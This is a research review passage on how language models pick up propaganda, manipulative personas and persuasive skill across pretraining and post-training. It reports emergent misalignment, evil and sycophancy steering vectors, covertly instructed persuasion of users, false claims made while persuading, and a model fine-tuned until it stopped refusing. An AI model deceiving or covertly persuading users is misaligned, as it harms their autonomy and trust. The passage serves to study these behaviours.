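Commercial models, which have had far more post-training, show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases, compared with 52.8% for other questions. When a language model did the judging, the figures for questions about China ran from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its language, answers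 in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free.

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated them on current models. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, this kind of favourability tended to be higher where press freedom was lower (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models also completed many more of the memorized phrases.

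The effect is still there after post-training, but nobody outside the companies can say whether post-training weakened it, because that would require testing the base versions of the same models. The audits also can't fully separate propaganda from other differences between languages. People writing in Chinese may simply be more favourable to China on average, and censorship removes criticism as well as adding praise. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations and base their argument on all six together. The studies make a fairly strong case that models pick up propaganda's claims, but they didn't measure whether models pick up its techniques. A model that calmly describes China as a democracy has adopted the state's claim but isn't necessarily arguing like a propagandist.

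In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) could compare training stages because they used Olmo 3. They classified 3.84% of the pretraining documents they sampled as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. Across eight policy issues, the positions taken by the models they studied correlated strongly with those in the models' training data (0.88, where 1 is perfect). The pattern was already present in most base models and persisted through post-training.

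Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about 6 to 1 in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, compared with 1.8 to 1 in its pretraining data. The political positions may have lasted because the model kept learning them in post-training. A sales tactic could last for the same reason if the example answers used in fine-tuning include some ordinary marketing copy. Ceron and colleagues measured only which policy positions the documents contained, not how their writers argued for them.

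### Fraud, techniques and writing about techniques

None of these studies counts the language of fraud. The 24 formats that Wettig and colleagues used include spam but not scams. They also sorted the text by topic, and put financial crime under "Finance & Business" with marketing, taxes and insurance. Fraud warnings, reports of fraud trials and advice on writing sales letters could therefore all fall into this category, which makes up 7.5% of the text. A web crawler can reach scam websites, fake reviews and scam letters reproduced in warnings, but not the phone calls and private messages where much fraud happens. A warning that quotes a scam letter in full exposes a model to both the technique and information about it.

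There is no count of text about persuasion and manipulation techniques either, and the effect of filtering on it is hard to guess. FineWeb-Edu's filter roughly quadruples the share of knowledge articles, some of which presumably explain confidence tricks. DCLM's filter nearly triples the share of creative writing, some of which features swindlers. But both filters reduce the share of text on finance and business, which probably includes much of the writing about marketing.

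To count techniques directly, researchers would need a detector that works on individual passages. Li and colleagues list one earlier collection built for detailed analysis of propaganda, which has 536 articles, compared with 118 million in theirs. Judge models could label far more text, but when a tactic is rare, even a small error rate can make most of the flagged pages mistakes. If one page in a thousand used false urgency, and a judge found every case but also wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the other pages, about ten out of every eleven flagged pages would be mistakes. Another approach is to start with the features inside a trained model and look for the web pages that activate them.

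## Do manipulative characters learned in pretraining remain inside the finished model?

Researchers can also look inside the model for what it learned from manipulative text. To predict the text of a novel, a forum argument or a scam letter, a model has to infer what sort of person is speaking and what that person would say next. Researchers call the characters a model can imitate this way personas. If a model can still imitate a swindler after fine-tuning, it can probably still use the swindler's tactics.

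### How to extract a persona vector

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four personas: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They define evil as actively seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering to people out of malice, and sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth. Their method came from Chen and colleagues, who developed it in 2025 for finished assistants, which will play a character when instructed to. A base model only continues text, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave it descriptions of a man called Alex instead.

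1. The model reads a description of Alex as cruel or as kind, then the start of a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". It continues the text. Twenty situations and five versions of the description give 100 combinations per persona.
2. A judge model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence and for whether it shows the intended character. The researchers discard any that don't score above 50 on both.
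3. At one chosen layer of the model, they subtract the average activation over the kind continuations, h̄₋, from the average over the cruel ones, h̄₊.

The result is the persona vector v:

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Steering changes the activation h at that layer as the model writes each token:

h_new = h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, gives a vector of length one. μ is the typical length of the steered model's activations, so c sets the size of the push relative to that length. For evil and sycophancy in the Olmo 3 base model, c was 0.5, so the push was half as long as a typical activation.

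The researchers then compared trait scores with and without steering on 20 different, neutral situations. One began "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business". An early checkpoint wrote that Alex would produce things nobody else could, but when steered with the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

### Early formation and late suppression

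The first usable vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method only works on a model that can write coherently. The timing varied by trait. Steering towards evil was near full strength almost at once, but steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect of the random and shuffled controls.

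Vectors from early in pretraining can steer the finished assistant, but later ones generally did so better. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining (1 means identical directions, and close to 0 means unrelated ones). This modest overlap may be why the early vectors can steer the assistant.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered the model after each stage of post-training. SFT weakened only the impolite vector, which makes sense because the example answers used in SFT are polite. The evil and sycophantic vectors lost much of their effect at the DPO stage, where the model first learns from rejected answers. The final round of reinforcement learning made little further difference. The researchers conclude that pretraining forms the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

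"Suppression" here means that the same steering had less effect after DPO, not that the model had been behaving badly and stopped. Steering raised the base model's average evil score in neutral situations by about 13 points, but without steering the average was less than 2 out of 100, so there was hardly any spontaneous evil for DPO to remove.

The comparison between the base model and the SFT model is also hard to interpret. Evil became easier to steer after SFT, possibly because of the switch to a chat format. The researchers' explanation is that vectors are easier to extract from models that follow instructions, but all the vectors in this test came from the base model, so extraction can't explain the change. The drop at DPO is more reliable because the SFT and DPO models both used the chat format.

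Most of this also held for Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with different training data. Vectors existed at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, and the finished Apertus was generally easier to steer than the finished Olmo 3. The exception was evil, for which vectors from before 13 trillion of the roughly 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. So in Apertus, the evil direction that still works after post-training formed only late in pretraining.

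### A villain is not a salesman

Someone who invents a deadline to sell a pottery class is usually friendly and wants to make money, not hurt anyone. One of the prompts for the evil persona describes nearly the opposite, a man whose words are "crafted not to persuade, but to wound". So a model could still write false urgency after losing this character entirely, and it could also keep the character without ever using it to sell anything.

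Evil and manipulation overlap somewhat. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil continuations by motive, the most common was harm as a means to an end, which is how a swindler harms people. They also extracted a version of the vector from sample conversations. In one, Alex advises keeping a worried colleague nervous so that they "try harder to keep you happy", which is clearly manipulative. This vector pointed in a rather different direction from the one based on descriptions (cosine similarity below 0.5), but each could bring out the behaviour the other was built from.

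*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues' original evil vector breaks down into narrower features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A higher evil score might therefore come entirely from features other than manipulation.

None of these studies extracted a vector for false urgency. Researchers could do so with little change to the method, by describing one seller who invents deadlines and another who doesn't, then running the same checkpoints. Steering with the vector may not work, since in at least one experiment steering failed to increase a model's attempts to persuade. If adding the vector did produce false urgency, that would show the vector can cause the tactic, but not that the model uses the vector when nobody adds it. To show that, researchers would have to find the vector active during ordinary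 writing and then show that weakening it changes the behaviour.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Research on emergent misalignment provides evidence of that kind. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one subject at a time. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The car advice presumably didn't cover Ponzi schemes, so the model must have learned about them earlier.

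To find what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining data. They then ran 44 prompts likely to elicit bad behaviour, picked 1,000 features that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning, and steered with each. They kept the ten with the strongest effects. Adding one of these features made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

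The most powerful of the ten features was called the toxic persona. In pretraining text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play a character. Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire. The toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors.

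Without any steering, the toxic persona became more active in all the misaligned models, and this increase perfectly distinguished them from the well-behaved ones. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, before the tests detected any misbehaviour. These models seem to use a character from pretraining without being steered to. But they were fine-tuned on harmful answers, so the result doesn't show that the character affects an ordinary assistant.

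Safety training protected against misalignment in some cases but not others. Under supervised fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned about as easily as the standard one. But when reinforcement learning was used on o3-mini, a reasoning model, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the one with it.

The change was also easy to reverse. Thirty-five training steps on secure code reduced the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after further training, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to have suppressed the general misbehaviour without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

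### Manipulation features in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice in the same field. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice. Comparing the two copies excludes changes caused only by the subject matter.

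Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play were more active in the harmful copies of all four models. Features related to refusals, empathy and being an assistant were less active. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with good or bad behaviour.

The researchers picked 126 features that seemed relevant and used them to steer well-behaved models. One in five of the features produced misaligned answers. The strongest, in Gemma 3, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% from harmful fine-tuning. This feature activates on requests for the assistant to become "uncensored" or "evil". The steered model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, which made it a caricature of an evil assistant rather than a subtle manipulator.

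Several weaker features are closer to persuasion. The table shows how often a well-behaved model gave misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened each feature. The last column shows what happened when they weakened it in a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice.

| Feature | Model | Responds to | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective mobilization rhetoric | Gemma 2 | Urgent calls to act together | 31.3% | 27.5% → 5.0% |
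| Propagandistic praise | Llama 3.1 | Over-the-top praise and grandiose titles | 24.6% | 22.9% → 2.9% |
| Abusive control language | Llama 3.1 | Descriptions of gaslighting and abuse | 20.8% | 22.9% → 6.7% |
| Machiavellian strategist | Qwen2.5 | Claims that the end justifies the means | 16.3% | 25.4% → 4.2% |
| Deceptive entrapment tactics | Gemma 2 | Luring people under false pretences | 7.1% | 27.5% → 28.3% |

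(The paper's main results give the Qwen model's starting rate as 20.7%.)

The models had learned to represent propaganda and coercive control, and weakening those features made the misaligned versions behave much better. The entrapment feature is the closest to a swindler's method, but it had the smallest effect in the table, and weakening it didn't help. This could mean that such deceit plays little part in emergent misalignment. It could also be a limit of the test, which counts only answers that a judge model finds badly out of line with human values. None of its eight open-ended questions measures how honestly a model sells something.

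The researchers chose the features subjectively, but steering alone doesn't explain the effects. In the three models where they also steered with random features from the same lists, misaligned answers averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features.

### Tracing the features back to web pages

Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages from Olmo 3's pretraining mix through the four models to see what kind of text might have taught the models these features. They ranked the pages by how strongly each of 23 features responded. The top pages included stories and fan sites about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic or political blog posts. Some features also responded strongly to adult advertising because of its urgent calls to action, which is the closest any of this evidence comes to false urgency.

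The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the researchers used Olmo 3's instead. The models probably saw similar pages, but a page can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. The sample also contained the same number of pages from each of 24 topics, so it can't show how common such pages are on the web. A direct test would require removing them and pretraining the model again, which the researchers couldn't afford.

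The researchers tested whether the pages could make a finished model misbehave. For each of three features, they selected 1,000 suitable pages, had a language model write a question that each page might answer, and cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

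GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Fine-tuning on this synthetic set raised misaligned answers to as much as 10.8%, with only 5% incoherent. The content of the pages also affected the results. At the highest learning rate, Gemma 3's rate of misaligned answers was 10.4% with pairs based on the selected pages, compared with 4.0% with pairs based on random pages.

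Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers point to that persona more efficiently. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the answers' form from that of their AI-generated wording. Both datasets included questions, but only the synthetic one had text written to answer them. Having people write the answers would help separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues similarly found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

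The failed fine-tuning is good evidence that training an assistant on a few villain stories doesn't turn it into a villain. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining, when a model is trained on vastly more text and its personas are still forming.

Training on stories can change how an assistant behaves under some conditions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short, AI-written stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned model did the same in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, up from 0.3% before fine-tuning, and never when the user stayed polite.

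The assistant also adopted quirks more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on stories in which the two kinds of characters had different quirks, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. A base model fine-tuned on the stories showed much the same pattern when prompted to play different characters.

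This may help explain why the villain pages had so little effect, since a villain doesn't much resemble an assistant. If pretraining works the same way, a kindly adviser who recommends a product to earn a commission could influence an assistant more than many film villains would. That is only a guess, because the stories were synthetic and the models were trained on them after pretraining.

### Is post-training a choice of character?

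Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. This is close to the Bayesian interpretation of preference optimization, with the model updating the probability it assigns to each possible speaker.

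The account explains emergent misalignment well. A person who slips security holes into code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. The same training doesn't have this effect if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because complying with a request is weak evidence of a person's character. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning a model on sales emails with invented deadlines might make it less honest about other things, and labelling the emails as examples of pushy selling might prevent this.

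*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* makes the testable prediction that the base model should already reveal a lot about how the finished assistant will behave, or everything on the strongest version of the view. The persona vectors from Olmo 3 support the weaker version. So does *Whether, Not Which* (2026), which found that emotions could be read as accurately from the activations of base models as from those of instruction-tuned models. Post-training rearranged representations that already existed in the base models.

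In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning seems to damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as making it play a darker one. They had four models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. Fine-tuning on secure code raised it to 48%, so some of the increase comes from fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code is secure. Answers for the same person also became less consistent, and in one Qwen model the activations for different people varied along fewer dimensions.

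*Story Imprinting* may also conflict with the persona selection model. The assistant in that paper picked up habits from stories with only human characters, and it isn't obvious why a story about someone else would be evidence about the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues raise several doubts themselves. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it acquires later, so researchers might find mostly old features even in a model with many new ones. Small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles also appear to learn some abilities from scratch. Like Lambert, Marks and colleagues think heavier reinforcement learning may leave a finished model less closely tied to its base model.

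Manipulation could also arise without a manipulative character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged, which learns to switch personas until one holds the user's attention, though none of the personas needs to have that goal. Searching the base model for manipulative characters would miss this, because the manipulation would lie in how the finished model learned to choose between otherwise harmless characters.

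## How persuasive are current models, and which training stage makes them so?

Researchers can use features and persona vectors to learn what a model can imitate, but they need experiments with people to measure how persuasive it is, because a model that can imitate a propagandist may still write propaganda that convinces nobody. Well over 100,000 people have taken part in such experiments. Nearly all of the experiments use finished assistants that researchers have told to persuade, so they measure how persuasive models can be, not how often models try to persuade anyone unprompted.

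### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison with humans. It reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

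The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were prompted to rely on information. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. Each had made the semifinals or better at a big international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

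| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The coached debaters' figures come from a separate analysis, so that row doesn't add up to quite the same total as the others.)

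The most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the same experiments.

Much of this lead came from the AI writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

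Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the number of claims probably explains most of the lead, but it can't explain all of it. Judging from the increase they report after coaching, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better.

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI competed against 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the fundraisers' increase of 6.6 pence.

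Most of the effects faded. The researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

The human persuaders may also have been less persuasive than people can be. They were all strangers to the participants and had to type every message, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better.

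### Persuasion in everyday use

Those participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to hold a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups.

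For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

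Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The researchers estimate that, on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would change about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero and was not detectable in any of the seven weekly surveys.

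Part of this tenfold gap arose because the arguments never reached many users. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for users the arguments never reached doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068.

That still leaves a fivefold difference. One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. A typical covert conversation included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14. These users weren't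 a random group, so that result is only suggestive.

Repeating covert arguments didn't seem to make them more persuasive. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for such arguments later received more than twice as many as users whose conversations had offered the fewest, but they didn't change their minds any more than those users did.

Both models behind the assistant were able to persuade people. In a separate test, one open conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. But the hidden instructions told the assistant to raise the subject at most once in a relevant session, and a filter removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced. A less restrained company might shift views more, although users rated even this version as slightly more biased than the ordinary assistant and were less willing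 to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues also scored replies with a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Replies written under the covert instructions scored higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages. If human raters have similar preferences, training on those preferences would discourage obvious persuasion more than subtle persuasion.

The experiment could overstate or understate how persuasive the assistant can be. The researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But they changed only the assistant's instructions and didn't train it to persuade.

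The gap is so large that researchers can't estimate a chatbot's political influence by multiplying the effect of one paid conversation by the number of users. The paid experiments are still useful for studying training, because they guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place, so researchers can compare the skill of different models.

### More pretraining or different post-training?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of where this skill comes from. It involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Much as in the later comparison with experts, participants rated a political statement before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them.

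To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned open models of very different sizes on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Since the post-training was identical, differences between these models should come mainly from pretraining. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining made a model 1.83 points more persuasive. Pretraining the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took about 5,000 times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest, so the trend implies a difference of nearly seven points between them.

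The best evidence on post-training comes from two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as the same size and attribute the difference to post-training. If they are right, the change in post-training added more than the 3.19 points they estimate overall for a hundredfold increase in pretraining. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. But OpenAI hasn't published exactly what it changed, so outsiders can't be sure that only the post-training differed.

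These results are good evidence that developers of leading models can now gain more persuasiveness from post-training than from making their models bigger, but they don't show that post-training supplied most of the skill. The 3.50 points came on top of the older GPT-4o's 8.62 points, and much of the lightly trained open models' effect came from pretraining.

Pretraining contributes some fairly basic skills. An earlier experiment, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), tested messages of about 200 words from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Larger models were more persuasive, but they were also better at writing legibly, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Models that often failed at these three things were not persuasive, and when the researchers adjusted for them, size no longer made a significant difference.

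The best models of 2024 already had perfect scores on all three, so the researchers expected single messages from larger models to be only slightly more persuasive. Conversation leaves more room for improvement. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A larger model may also be able to answer objections with more facts, though neither study tested this directly.

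### Choosing good replies and imitating them

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive in two ways. The first was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The second used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

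Using the reward model to choose replies added 2.32 points in the open models. SFT added only 0.26, which could easily be chance. The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.63 points on average in commercial models. The researchers suggest that those models write more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

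This method doesn't change the chat model. The lightly trained model wrote every reply that participants saw, so it could already produce the more persuasive ones, though not reliably. In theory, preference optimization could use the same variation in persuasiveness.

The result fits the view that post-training draws out abilities the model already has, at least for small gains. It can't completely separate the effect of pretraining from that of the 100,000 fine-tuning conversations, but those were ordinary chats and presumably taught the models little about changing people's political views.

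The reason SFT failed is less clear. Many of the 9,000 conversations may have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, not because the model argued well, so imitating them would teach the model little. The reward model also learned from conversations that went badly, while SFT trained the chat model only on successful ones.

### Facts, and how many of them were wrong

In the same study, the researchers assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The most successful, an instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

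Two well-known techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing connects a policy to the listener's moral values, so a model might defend a climate policy to a patriotic listener as a way to protect the country. Deep canvassing means asking people about their views at length before arguing. Both may need more patience or trust than a nine-minute chat allows, or the time they take may leave less room for evidence.

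Across the eight prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o averaged more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. But the information prompt doesn't suit every model, and similar instructions have made some GPT models less persuasive.

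An AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table gives the effect of each change in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining, same chat training | +1.83 | Rises with size |
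| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model chooses replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Information prompt instead of a plain one | +2.29 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, compared with all other prompts |

In the first row, unlike the others, the larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones with the same light chat training. Models can therefore become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Accuracy fell when developers or researchers changed the post-training, the method for choosing replies, or the prompt.

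False claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appear because a model trying to make 25 claims in a short conversation runs out of facts it knows well.

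People are poor at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In the later comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Training a model to change minds would therefore do little to discourage false claims, unless something else in the training penalized them.

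The importance of information complicates the question of whether manipulative tactics survive fine-tuning. Giving people information, the most effective way to change political opinions in these experiments, looked more like rational persuasion than like false urgency, guilt or other manipulative tactics. But nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, and more than a third of the claims may be wrong, as they were for the newer GPT-4o with the information prompt. This is close to the hard case of flooding someone with facts, except that the claims are less accurate.

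### Persuading people to act

Facts matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

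In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the least effective way to get signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and moving from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added the most, 23.7 points. The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signatures was close to zero in both experiments.

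One reason may be that the two measures reflect different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. People who already want nuclear disarmament don't need more facts to convince them, but they may need a reason to sign now.

Several of the eight strategies are familiar sales techniques. One asked for a small commitment first, and another encouraged people to think about how much they would regret not acting. Neither has to be manipulative, but both resemble the tactics that models could have learned from sales copy more than a list of facts does. If pretraining on such text gives models an advantage, it is more likely to show in what people do than in what they say they believe. Most persuasion experiments, including those that compare different kinds of training, measure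 only beliefs.

The strategies differed much less in their effect on signatures than on attitudes. Even the weakest one greatly increased signatures, so a model may not need any particular tactic to get people who already agree with it to sign something.

### A smaller study with the opposite result

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training methods in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. SFT made their model more persuasive, and preference optimization produced no further gain.

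The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model that another developer had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they fine-tuned it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories until it complied. They then trained it with SFT on a collection of written arguments, and finally with preference optimization similar to DPO. For the last stage, they paired arguments for the same claim where one had changed readers' opinions more than the other.

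The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these three versions, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. Each participant read about ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models tailored their arguments to each participant's age, politics and values.

| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
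|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same model after SFT on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimization too | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) increased persuasiveness by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but statistically significant effect. The 0.03 gain from preference optimization was well within the range expected by chance.

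The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because their models had very different starting points. The models in the 2025 study could already hold a conversation and follow instructions to persuade before SFT on persuasive examples began. Dalmiere and colleagues applied SFT to a model that had just undergone three rounds of training on conspiracy websites. Part of the gain may simply come from teaching that model to write short arguments about Puerto Rico, which the experiment required and most of those websites don't contain. That would match the 2024 finding that staying on topic and arguing for the right side explained most of the difference between large and small models.

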